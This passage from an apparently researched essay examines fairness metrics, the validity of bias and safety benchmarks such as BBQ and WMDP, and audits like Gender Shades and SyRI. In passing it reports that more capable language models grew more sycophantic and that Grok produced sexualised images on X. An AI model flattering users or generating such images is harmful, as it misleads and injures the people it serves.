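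The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal, or if the system never flags anyone wrongly, since the false positive rate is then zero in both groups. COMPAS meets neither condition, so whoever uses it has to accept some inequality. Chouldechova calculated that if PPV stays equal, lowering the Black false positive rate to the white level would mean missing about 70% of Black reoffenders. A court could instead equalise both error rates by setting a different cutoff for each race, but then two people with the same score could get different treatment because of their race.

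### Choosing among the measures

The theorem does not determine which measure to prefer. The case for comparing false positive rates is that false positives harm innocent people. Chouldechova considers a policy where flagged defendants get the maximum sentence and everyone else gets the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the average racial gap in sentences is then the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the two sentences. If the maximum were 12 months longer than the minimum, ProPublica's figures would imply that Black defendants who would not reoffend get sentences two and a half months longer, on average, than white defendants who would not reoffend.

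The argument for equal PPV or calibration is that people who act on a score need it to mean the same thing for everyone. A group's false positive rate can also be high because its base rate is high, even if the system's predictions for each member are as accurate as the evidence allows. Unequal error rates therefore don't prove that a model is badly made, though a person jailed because of a false positive is still harmed.

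The harm each kind of error does also depends on how the score is used. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, point out that a false positive in criminal justice can keep someone locked up. When software screens CVs, a false positive makes a little extra work for the employer, while a false negative can end a good candidate's chances.

Several recent works try to make choosing a measure more systematic. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes decision diagrams and rules of thumb, and notes that even the choice between a difference and a ratio can matter. False positive rates of 40% and 10% have the same ratio as rates of 4% and 1%, but the first pair differs by 30 percentage points and the second by 3. In Barcelona, the shortlisting rates for mid-salary jobs were only two percentage points apart,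 yet their ratio fell below the warning threshold because both rates were low.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) proposes a framework in which the person choosing a measure must state, among other things, how much a decision benefits or harms the people affected. The standard measures are special cases of this framework, each with its own moral assumptions. For example, a false positive rate counts every wrong flag equally, whether it leads to a night in jail or a year.

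Most measures also define fairness as equality. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) sets out alternatives, including a rule based on John Rawls's philosophy that rates a system by how well the worst-off group does, and another that gives extra weight to benefits for disadvantaged people. In the example above, a company could equalise the false positive rates by raising Group B's from 0.10 to 0.40, which would wrongly flag 240 more people without helping anyone in Group A. This would not count as an improvement under the rule based on Rawls.

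People without technical training may not want the fairness measures that experts use. *I think this is fair* (2025) asked stakeholders to choose measures and match them to features of a system. They most often chose counterfactual fairness, which asks whether a decision would change if the same person belonged to a different group. AI experts more often use measures that are easy to calculate and common in legal work, such as demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates. Twenty participants used two or more measures, depending on the feature. This is reasonable, but it makes it harder for a company to report fairness as a single number.

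### When a system predicts the wrong thing

All the error rates above depend on the recorded outcome being the right one. Both critics and defenders of COMPAS wanted to know who would commit another crime, but their data showed only whom the police had caught. Chouldechova cites FBI figures that put police clearance rates at 46% for violent crimes and 19.4% for property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often than those from another, the base rates, PPV and error rates are all wrong, and nobody can correct them from arrest records alone.

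In health care, researchers have been able to compare what a system predicted with what its users wanted to know. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, 2019) studied commercial software that picks patients for "high-risk care management", a programme that gives people with complex illnesses extra appointments and dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

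The researchers had diagnoses, test results and costs for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Unusually, they also had the software's inputs and scores and knew exactly what it was built to predict. For the programme, the hospital automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% and asked doctors to consider anyone in the top 45%.

At the score that triggered automatic identification, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than white patients with the same scores. The software did not use race, but it used predicted cost as a stand-in for future illness. The hospital's Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty,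 distrust of doctors and discrimination by doctors could all lead to less care and therefore lower bills.

The software's scores were well calibrated for cost, which it was designed to predict. At the median score, care the following year cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. An auditor who checked only cost would have found almost nothing wrong, even though the scores were badly calibrated for health.

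To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. The Black share of the patients identified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%, but the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which could not be known in advance. A more realistic estimate comes from models that the researchers trained themselves, identical except for what they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs, such as emergency visits, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The patients chosen by the chronic-conditions model accounted for 12.1% of all costs, a fairly small drop from 16.5% for those chosen by the total-cost model.

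Doctors did little to correct the problem. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have made the share 18.3%, and picking the ones with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%. Having a person make the final decision was therefore a weak safeguard, although administrative rules that the researchers could not observe also affected who joined.

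The researchers then took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own records of 3.7 million patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Together they tried a new target that combined health and cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

This test used stored data. The manufacturer and the researchers hoped to include the improvements in a later version of the software, but the study does not show that they did, or that more Black patients received care or became healthier. The new target also included a prediction of health, so some improvement on a measure of health was to be expected. The experiment does show that the manufacturer could reduce the bias using the same data, without replacing the rest of the model.

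### What the numbers leave out

Selbst and colleagues object that all this work encourages people to treat fairness as a property of software. Judges decide whom to detain, and they follow risk scores inconsistently. A vendor may promise that its cutoffs will keep racial gaps below a certain level, but that guarantee fails if judges override the score more often for one group. Introducing a score can also change what judges care about. At sentencing, a risk score draws attention to whether someone is dangerous, although punishment has other purposes, such as rehabilitation, that nobody has quantified.

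They also argue that no formula captures what people mean by discrimination. Firing someone because of their race is illegal, but firing the same person for another reason may be lawful, even though the outcome is the same. In US employment law, a low disparate impact ratio is only the start of the inquiry. The employer can respond that its test is necessary for the job, and the worker can then try to show that an equally effective and less discriminatory test was available.

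Their most basic complaint is that researchers who start with a model and try to make it fairer never ask whether anyone should have built it. They think that starting with technology may be the wrong approach when people disagree about what a fair decision is. They call for strong resistance to introducing any system that would depend on things nobody can measure. The results from COMPAS give this view some support. Of the Broward County defendants it flagged as likely to commit a violent crime, only 20% had a new arrest for one within two years. But a court that stops using a poor score must still decide whom to release. Chouldechova would reply that statistical tools tend to be more accurate than professionals' unaided judgement, and that human judges may be biased too.

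The main argument for measuring unfair treatment is that harm is easy to deny without numbers. An employer who rejects one applicant can nearly always find a reason. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) notes that discrimination which is hard to detect in a single case can become visible in figures for a whole population, even when nobody openly used race or sex. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) argues that discrimination should be easier to prove against an algorithm than against a person, because investigators can examine the choices that went into the algorithm. This depends on laws that regulate how companies design their algorithms, and the paper warns that without such laws discrimination could become even harder to detect.

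With the health software, for example, no doctor treating one patient could have seen that Black patients needed to be sicker to get the same score. The manufacturer confirmed the problem only after outsiders had measured it.

In *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2020) argue that fairness measures can help diagnose a problem, but that passing one does not make a system just. This middle position seems right. They add that diagnosing a problem does not solve it, since homelessness continues even though everyone knows about it. Selbst and colleagues do not reject mathematics either, and would probably accept much of this. A bad result on a fairness measure can disprove a claim that a system treats groups alike, but a good result proves much less, because the system may fail another measure or be predicting the wrong thing.

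Abebe and colleagues say the four-fifths benchmark, a diagnostic measure, has become a target that some employers enforce strictly while overlooking other kinds of discrimination. Wright and colleagues (2024), cited by Galdón-Clavell, found that 96% of the bias audits published under New York City's hiring law reported passing ratios. But only 5% of the employers covered by the law had published an audit, so the audits are weak evidence about the rest.

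## Do tests of language models measure the harms they name?

Tests of language models do not reliably measure the harms they name. Tests with the same label often rank the same models differently, and some scores depend more on a model's general ability than on the harm in the test's name. A company can therefore report a good score for bias or safety that is weak evidence of how often its model harms people in use.

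Classifiers are easier to test than chatbots. COMPAS had one fairly narrow purpose, and reporters could check its scores against later arrests. A chatbot may help the same person with a job application, a tax form and a bedtime story. It answers in free text, and most of its answers can't be checked against a later record or a single right answer. If it calls the nurse "she" in nearly every story it writes about one, that pattern may be a problem even though no single story is wrong, and people disagree about how much it matters.

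Researchers mostly test language models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. A benchmark has construct validity to the degree that it measures what its makers say it measures.

### From "stereotyping" to a number

Political scientists have long had the same difficulty with concepts such as democracy and ideology. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a framework from them that separates four levels of measurement. Their own example is text that demeans social groups, but the same steps work for stereotyping:

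| Level | What it is | Stereotyping in a chatbot's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by the word | Insults, jokes, flattering generalisations, nurses who are always women, guesses about a stranger's abilities |
| Systematised concept | One explicit definition, tied to something observable | The answer gives a person a trait because of their age, sex or ethnicity, and nothing in the conversation supports it |
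| Measurement instrument | The procedure for applying the definition | Written guidelines, trained people who mark each answer, and a rule for adding up the marks |
| Measurement | The result | 12 of 1,000 answers |

A test can go wrong at any step. The definition in the second row covers a chatbot that assumes an old man can't use a phone, but it probably misses one that makes 95% of its fictional nurses women, because no single story looks wrong. Someone who thinks this skew is the main problem should object to the definition, because better counting would not make the test detect it.

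Wallach and colleagues want researchers to define a harm separately from designing the test for it, partly so that people without technical training can take part. The teachers in Hawai'i who objected to what ChatGPT left out about Captain Cook's death were arguing about a definition, in this case what counts as misrepresentation.

Researchers often skip the second level. Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024), in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, give the example of asking crowdworkers to label answers as stereotyping or not, without first defining stereotyping. The workers then have to use their own definitions, so nobody knows what the total number of answers labeled as stereotyping means.

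Even with a good definition, researchers have no agreed set of correct scores to check a test against. Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of indirect evidence, and most of the results below come from two of them. Tests of the same concept should tend to rank models similarly (convergent validity), and their rankings should be less similar to those from tests of other concepts (discriminant validity).

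### How BBQ works

BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for QA (question answering), is one of the most widely used tests of bias. Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021) wrote 325 templates by hand, each about a stereotype already documented as harmful, and expanded them into 58,492 questions. The templates cover nine kinds of bias, including age, disability, race and religion.

Here is an invented item in the same style. In its ambiguous form, the model reads only that a 20-year-old and a 70-year-old were waiting in a phone repair shop. The clarified form adds that the 20-year-old had forgotten his password again and the 70-year-old was showing him how to reset it. The model then gets one of two questions and has to choose one of the two people or an answer such as "cannot be determined". The right answers are:

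| | Who was bad with phones? | Who was good with phones? |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous form | Cannot be determined | Cannot be determined |
| Clarified form | The 20-year-old | The 70-year-old |

The ambiguous form tests whether the model relies on the stereotype that old people are bad with technology. The clarified form tests whether it still follows the stereotype when plain evidence contradicts it. Other versions swap the two people, so that the right answer sometimes fits the stereotype. The test includes two opposite questions because a model might tend to name the 70-year-old whatever the question.

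BBQ produces an accuracy score and a bias score. For ambiguous items, the bias score is:

(1 − accuracy) × [2 × (stereotyped answers / answers that name a person) − 1]

Suppose Model A gets 100 ambiguous items. It correctly answers "cannot be determined" 60 times and names a person 40 times, and 30 of those 40 answers fit the stereotype. Its bias score is 0.4 × (2 × 30/40 − 1) = 0.2, or 20%. Model B names a person 60 times, but only 30 of those answers fit the stereotype, so its bias score is zero. A buyer who wants to avoid stereotypes but sees only accuracy would choose Model A, even though it is more biased.

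The models that Parrish and colleagues tested did badly on ambiguous items. None got more than 67.5% right, and up to 77% of a model's errors fitted the stereotype. On clarified items, the models were up to 3.4 percentage points more accurate when the right answer fitted the stereotype than when it didn't.

Parrish and colleagues warned that a low bias score would not show that a model was unbiased. Most categories have only about 25 templates, all written for American English speakers, and a score near zero means only that the model's errors on those templates did not consistently lean one way. Companies have relied on BBQ anyway. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026, BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark either company reported, according to *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026).

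### Do tests with the same name agree?

Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities such as reasoning and 39 for aspects of safety such as bias, privacy and refusing harmful requests. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, ranked the models on every benchmark and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 means the orders are unrelated, and −1 means one order is the reverse of the other.

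They first dropped eight benchmarks. On four of these, the best model barely beat the median one. The other four mainly measured whether models used the required answer format. One called for single-word replies, but the correct answers to 52 of its questions were two words long, and 47 models got all 52 wrong.

Among the remaining 48, benchmarks for the same capability agreed fairly well, but those for the same safety concept often did not. The average correlation was 0.29 higher for capabilities. For bias, refusal and detecting unsafe content, many pairs of benchmarks had correlations near or below zero, so a model that looked good on one could easily look bad on another. A separate group based at IBM also found that widely used bias tests ranked the same models differently (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025, *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*).

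How closely two sets of scores agreed often depended more on the design of the benchmarks than on their subject. The average correlation between scores for different groups on the same benchmark was 0.72 higher than between scores for the same group on different benchmarks. This suggests that "gender bias" is not one stable property of a model, because if it were, a model's gender score on BBQ should resemble its gender score on other tests. Benchmarks that used another language model to grade free-text answers also tended to agree with each other, even when they covered different concepts.

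BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. The average absolute correlation was 0.15 higher (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). The difference was 0.12 for models released before October 2024 and 0.18 for later ones. Desai and colleagues suggest that a model can name a person in an ambiguous item because it is prejudiced or because it reasons poorly, and accuracy does not distinguish between these causes.

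The clarified items may be a more likely cause. Desai and colleagues averaged accuracy over both forms, but Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, had already scored them separately on an older set of models. More capable models tended to do better on the clarified items (a correlation of 0.77 with general ability) and worse on the ambiguous ones (−0.37). If newer models behave similarly, companies could make BBQ more informative by reporting accuracy on the two forms separately, along with the bias score.

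Weak correlations between tests don't prove that any of them is badly made, because "bias" may cover several real problems that don't rise and fall together. Desai and colleagues compare this to the Apgar score for newborn babies, which combines five signs that need not correlate. The researchers chose the groupings themselves, often from vague descriptions, and did not remove the effect of general ability, which can raise scores on many unrelated tests. BBQ accuracy may therefore reflect bias as well as reasoning. Whatever the cause, one bias score is a poor substitute for another, so a company that reports only one leaves out a lot of information.

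### Abstract tests and realistic tasks

In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) checked whether "trick tests" predict bias in more ordinary tasks. Trick tests pose questions that few people would ask a chatbot, such as asking it to guess which of two strangers is bad with phones. The researchers tested seven models (three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM) for stereotypes about gender and work.

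In one abstract test, the researchers gave the models sentences in which a physician hires a secretary because "he" or "she" is overwhelmed with clients, and asked whom the pronoun meant. In another, the models continued a fragment such as "accountant is", and the researchers compared the probabilities of male and female words. For the realistic tasks, the models wrote a bedtime story about a child who grows up to do a certain job, a short profile of a product's typical user (a "user persona"), and a reading exercise for someone learning English. They wrote at least 30 texts per task for each of 40 occupations, and the researchers counted pronouns to decide whether each text was about a man or a woman.

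The researchers found no correspondence between the abstract measures of bias and the realistic tasks. Of the three Llama models, the middle-sized one was the least biased on all three abstract measures. When the researchers applied the same measures to three realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons, and about three would be expected by chance. The realistic tasks also gave conflicting results, so a test based on bedtime stories may not predict bias in language exercises either.

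This is a small study of old models and one type of stereotype. It ranked only three Llama models, too few to detect a moderate relationship. Lum and colleagues also wrote the prompts rather than taking them from real users, and they assumed that stereotyped stories affect what children think they can become. Their tasks are closer to ordinary use than BBQ is, but they still measure the text a model produces rather than whether that text harms anyone.

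No one seems to have directly replicated the result on newer models, but two later studies support parts of it. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, on datasets from nine uses such as medicine, recruitment and translation. A model that did well in one use often did badly in another. GPT-4.1, for example, scored 0.77 out of 1 for fairness in recommending films but 0.10 on a mental health dataset.

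Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, asked about the same stereotypes in different ways. They put 200 statements to eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Across five wordings of the same question, models changed their answer for 17.1% of the statements. Some of that was chance, because models also change their answers when an identical question is repeated. With three attempts each, answers changed in 10.5% of cases when the wording varied and 6.3% when it didn't. Rewording had little effect on the overall ranking of models, but changing the task format had more. Across four formats, 9 of the 28 possible pairs of models swapped places at least once.

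Unrealistic tasks are also common outside research on bias. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences, on topics from reasoning to writing code. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested concepts, such as "harmlessness". Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest could not easily tell whether differences between models were real or due to chance. Just over half (53.4%) presented any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

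Agreement between two experts reviewing the same paper was only moderate, so these percentages are approximate. The review includes no papers published after 2024, and later benchmarks may be better.

### What better tests cost

Mekky and colleagues tried to make bias scores reflect how much damage biased answers could do. They gave datasets from medicine, law, recruitment and mental health a weight of 3, those from education, recommendation and translation a weight of 2, and those from news summaries and general chat a weight of 1. A model's total is the weighted average of its fairness scores:

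total = 100 × (sum of weight × score) / (sum of weights)

They acknowledge that the weights are a matter of judgement. Translation, for example, has no single correct weight, because a mistranslated film review is a nuisance but a mistranslated prescription could kill someone.

They report that weighting changed the ranking of models considerably, but their table does not support this. For every model, the "unweighted" score in the table is its BBQ score. GPT-4.1 came second on BBQ and fifth on the weighted total, but it also comes fifth in a plain average of all 12 datasets, scoring 48.6 points compared with 47.5 with the weights. The ranking changed because the total covers more uses than BBQ does, and the weights had little effect. Like the total, BBQ separated the five larger models from the three small Llama models, but it was a poor guide to the order of the five.

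Broad testing can be expensive. Gan and colleagues collected 641,600 responses for their main dataset, and Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours of computing on H200s, which are powerful AI chips. But repeating such tests may be fairly cheap once someone has written the questions. Gan and colleagues simulated smaller audits with 200 responses per model. When all 200 used the same wording and task, the bias score differed from the full set's score by an average of 10.6 percentage points. When the researchers drew the 200 at random from all the wordings and conditions, the error fell to 1.9 points. A company could therefore improve many existing tests by varying the questions, without increasing their number.

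Even a broad set of questions may not resemble what users ask. Gan and colleagues gave all their conditions equal weight because they had no records of real use, so their method can't show how often people get a biased answer.

To estimate how often a harm occurs in ordinary use, researchers need a sample of real conversations. Chouldechova and colleagues describe how the makers of a hypothetical search chatbot could measure stereotyping in its answers to typical users. The makers would have to define stereotyping, choose the users and period to study, draw a representative sample of conversations, and report a rate with a margin of error. If they instead used conversations from red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad answers, they would greatly overestimate how common stereotyping was. Red-teaming is still useful for discovering what can go wrong.

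Measuring these harms takes many hours of work, because someone has to write guidelines, try them out and train the people who mark the answers. Wallach and colleagues note that crowdworkers are probably the cheapest choice but may need more training, while linguists and members of the affected groups notice different things. Measuring rare harms also requires large samples. If one answer in 1,000 contains a stereotype, a random sample of 5,000 will contain only about five, too few to compare groups of users. The conversations are also private and usually held by the company, so outside auditors have trouble getting access to them, as they do with other systems.

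### Tests of dangerous behaviour

Tests of the dangers that worry existential-risk researchers have the same weaknesses. Ren and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, examined whether "safety" scores measure anything apart from general ability. They combined a dozen standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each model, then calculated its rank correlation with each safety score. They adjusted the safety scores so that higher always meant safer. These are some of the results for chat models:

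| Test | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Hard science questions, used to study how people can supervise more capable AI | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
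| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get around safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability. A company could train a larger model, see its scores on these benchmarks rise and advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". In their example from bias research, Google DeepMind reported accuracy on BBQ's clarified items as a safety result, although Parrish and colleagues had included those items mainly for comparison with the ambiguous ones. Most of the bias tests that Ren and colleagues examined did not track capability closely, so bias research did better on this point than much of technical safety research.

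An improvement can be real even when the correlation is high. A model that knows more probably repeats fewer misconceptions, and its users benefit. But the score is poor evidence that the company's safety work caused the improvement, or that the model is safer overall. The same growth in ability also made models more sycophantic and gave them more knowledge relevant to weapons.

Ren and colleagues go further and conclude that alignment theory, the attempt to derive research problems from large future dangers, is a counterproductive guide for safety research. Their data can't establish that. MT-Bench measures whether people like a model's answers, so its close correlation with capability shows that it is a bad test of whether a model would pursue its own goals. The correlation doesn't show that the danger is imaginary or that thinking about it is a waste of time.

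Tests of dangerous behaviour can also be as artificial as BBQ. The study by Desai and colleagues includes a benchmark on "advanced AI risk" in which models choose between two answers, and the score is how often they choose the one that matches the behaviour being tested. These choices may not predict what a model does when it runs software on someone's computer, just as the abstract gender tests did not predict bias in bedtime stories.

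WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions, and a model counts as safer when it gets fewer right. Desai and colleagues marked refusals as wrong answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 questions they used. Its low score could mean that it didn't know the answers or that it knew them and declined to give them. If it knew them, someone who got around its safeguards could still obtain them.

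## When has this work reduced harm?

AI ethics research has often led companies to change their products, and in a few cases later measurements have shown an improvement. Evidence that fewer people were harmed is much rarer. The best example may be the chatbot Grok, which in January 2026 stopped posting most of the sexualised images it had been making on the social media site X, though researchers were only one of several groups putting pressure on its owner.

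The evidence that this work reduced harm can be, from weakest to strongest, a company's promise, a changed product, a better measured result, or fewer people harmed. A company can keep its promise by making a change that has no effect, and a changed product can do better on a test without affecting anyone's life. For example, the repaired health software did much better when tested on stored records, but nobody has shown that more Black patients received care as a result.

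| Case | What changed | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Face analysis software, 2018 | Three companies released more accurate versions | Better measured result |
| Police face recognition in Detroit, 2024 | Police accepted limits on arrests | Changed practice |
| SyRI, a Dutch fraud detection system, 2020 | The government stopped using it after losing in court | System withdrawn, but a similar method survived |
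| Twitter's photo cropping, 2021 | Twitter stopped cropping most photos on phones | Fewer people affected, though the harm was slight |
| Grok's images on X, 2026 | X restricted what Grok would make, and for whom | Probably fewer people harmed on X |
| EU ban on "nudification" tools, 2026 | Such tools became illegal | Changed law, too recent to have measured results |

Whether researchers caused the change is a separate question. A company often hears from journalists, campaigners, customers and politicians at about the same time.

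### Gender Shades and its follow-up

Gender Shades tested software that guesses from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru suspected that existing test photo collections hid the software's mistakes. In some collections fewer than a quarter of the faces were women's, and in one only about 5% had darker skin. A program could misjudge half of those darker faces and lose less than three percentage points of overall accuracy.

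They therefore built a more balanced set from official photographs of members of parliament in three African and three European countries. Women made up 44.6% of the faces, and people with darker skin made up 46.4%, according to a dermatologist's scale. In May 2017 they ran the photos through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells its software as Face++. Overall error rates were between 6% and 12%, but they were between 21% and 35% for darker-skinned women and below 1% for lighter-skinned men.

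Buolamwini and Gebru disclosed the results in stages, much as security researchers do with software flaws. On 19 December 2017 they sent the three companies a version of the paper that named none of them, giving them time to respond. *The New York Times* named the companies on 9 February 2018, and Buolamwini presented the paper at the first FAccT conference two weeks later. Naming competitors together was useful because once one improved its product, the others would look worse.

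IBM released a new version 66 days after the private notice, just before the conference. Microsoft and Megvii followed in late June, a day apart. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, then repeated the test on 21 August 2018 and added two companies that Gender Shades had not examined, Amazon and Kairos. The gap in this table is the difference in error rates between the group each product served worst and the group it served best, in percentage points:

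| Company | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 | Error for darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.52 | 1.52% |
| Megvii (Face++) | 33.7 | 3.6 | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.71 | 16.97% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.50 | 22.50% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.37 | 31.37% |

The improvement did not make results worse for anyone else. Overall error fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points at the three companies, so they had both a commercial and a moral reason to fix the problem.

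IBM's results also show why someone outside the company should measure its error rates. On its own copy of the test, IBM reported a 3.46% error rate for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini found. IBM had counted only the answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence, which left out the harder cases.

### Did the audit cause the improvement?

The timing suggests that Gender Shades led to the improvements, at least in part. All three companies released new versions of their systems within about six months of being notified, and the improvements were largest for darker-skinned women, the group at the centre of the study. IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates.

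The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks. Nobody had tested their products in 2017, so they may have been improving just as fast from a worse starting point. Raji and Buolamwini chose Amazon after learning that police were using its software, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to Gender Shades, so the selection was not random either. Kairos seems to have taken the study seriously, yet its product still misclassified more than a fifth of darker-skinned women. Companies may have needed to see their own names in the results, or Kairos, a much smaller firm, may have needed more time.

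Press coverage, civil rights campaigns and ordinary competition to make better software also put pressure on the companies. Some of that pressure came from the audit, because reporters and campaigners were quoting its numbers. The audit probably led the companies to improve their software sooner, but there is no way to tell how much of the improvement they would have made anyway.

The companies could also have learned to do well on this particular test. Buolamwini and her colleagues kept the photographs from them until after the re-test, which makes direct copying unlikely. But the original paper gave enough detail for a company to assemble a similar set, as IBM did. A program that handles official portraits of politicians may also still struggle with worse photographs.

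A more serious limit is that guessing someone's gender is a different task from identifying a suspect. The companies had improved their gender classifiers by 2019, when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 programs, many designed to check whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Black and Asian faces as for white ones, depending on the program. These errors can do more harm than a wrong guess about gender, which is usually an insult or a nuisance, because a false match can get someone arrested.

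IBM's attempt to make its face recognition software less biased created a new problem. The company assembled a large and varied collection of faces from photographs on Flickr, and the people in them had never agreed to have their pictures used to train face recognition.

### From IBM and Amazon to the police in Detroit

In June 2020, during the protests over the police murder of George Floyd, IBM announced that it was leaving the general-purpose face recognition market. Amazon stopped police from using its product for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to US police until Congress passed a law. Campaigners had been citing Gender Shades and its follow-up for two years, including in a letter from Amazon shareholders, so the research had helped build the case for these decisions. The protests seem to explain why all three companies acted in the same week.

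These promises varied in strength. In May 2021, Amazon extended its pause until further notice, but the pause applied to police comparing faces in criminal investigations, with an exception for missing people. The Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* reports that IBM no longer makes face recognition or analysis software and that Microsoft decided to retire its gender classifier. But in 2023, IBM won a £54.7 million contract to build a biometrics system for the British government, with face matching for police and immigration officials. IBM said this was consistent with its promise, which had covered only "general purpose" products.

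Police could still buy from other vendors. Detroit's police department used software from a smaller company, DataWorks Plus, which matched a blurred image from a shop's camera to the driving licence photo of Robert Williams, a Black man. The police then showed six photographs, including his, to a security contractor who had only seen the video, and she picked him. In January 2020 officers arrested him in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours over a watch theft he had nothing to do with.

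Williams sued with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union and law students at the University of Michigan. Under a settlement in June 2024, the city paid him $300,000, and Detroit police can no longer arrest someone because of a face recognition match alone. They also cannot rely on a match followed directly by a photo line-up, and must have some independent evidence before they show a witness the matched person's photo. The software picks people who look like the suspect, so a witness may well pick the same wrong person.

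Research played a modest part in the settlement, which requires police training on the higher rate of false matches that researchers had measured for people of colour. The settlement resulted mainly from Williams's own case and his lawyers' ability to get police records.

It is hard to tell whether the new rules have prevented arrests. Detroit police wrongly arrested at least three people after false matches in the roughly five years before the settlement. At that rate, the chance of no such arrest in the next two years would be about 30%, even if the rules had no effect. The settlement also requires the police to review cases since 2017 in which they used face recognition to get an arrest warrant. That review could show how many mistakes went unnoticed, which would be more informative than counting new lawsuits.

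### SyRI and the Dutch courts

In the Netherlands, campaigners stopped a system called SyRI (System Risk Indication) without showing that it had made any mistakes. SyRI combined government records on matters such as work, housing, debt, taxes and benefits to flag people who might be committing fraud. The government used it in poorer neighbourhoods. It did not disclose how the risk model worked or tell people when the system had flagged them.

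Privacy groups, a trade union federation and two well-known writers sued the state. Philip Alston, then the United Nations expert on extreme poverty and human rights, wrote to the court in their support. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that preventing fraud was a legitimate aim, but objected that neither they nor the people affected could check how the system worked or whether it treated neighbourhoods and groups unfairly.

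The system's secrecy helped to win the case, because the state had to justify its intrusion into people's lives and could not do so without explaining the system. This argument works mainly against governments, since human rights conventions do not usually bind private companies in the same way.

The government did not appeal, and it stopped using SyRI. In 2022, however, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports found that officials had kept using a stripped-down version of the method. The ruling ended one legal basis for this kind of profiling, but nobody has published a count of people wrongly investigated before and after it, so the number of people it spared is unknown.

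### Twitter's image cropping

Twitter's own researchers had an easier task, because they had access to the model and their employer was willing to stop using it. The site used the model to predict which part of a photo people would look at first, and cropped the preview around that point. In September 2020, users began posting tall images with a white face at one end and a Black face at the other, and found that the preview often showed the white face. Twitter replied that it had tested the model for bias before release and found none.

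Three of the company's researchers, Kyra Yee, Uthaipon Tantipongpipat and Shubhanshu Mishra, then tested the software on many randomly paired photographs. It departed from equal treatment by 4% in favour of white people over Black people and by 8% in favour of women over men. These differences were smaller than the users' examples had suggested. The researchers also argued that equalising the numbers would not address the main problem, because people should decide how to present their own photographs.

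In May 2021 Twitter began showing ordinary photos in full on phones. The software could no longer favour anyone in a photo that it didn't crop, so a re-test was hardly necessary. But the harm was small and easy to fix, and Twitter gave up almost nothing. Ordinary users had also found the problem after the company had missed it in its own checks. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and dismissed most of its AI ethics team within days.

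### Grok's images on X

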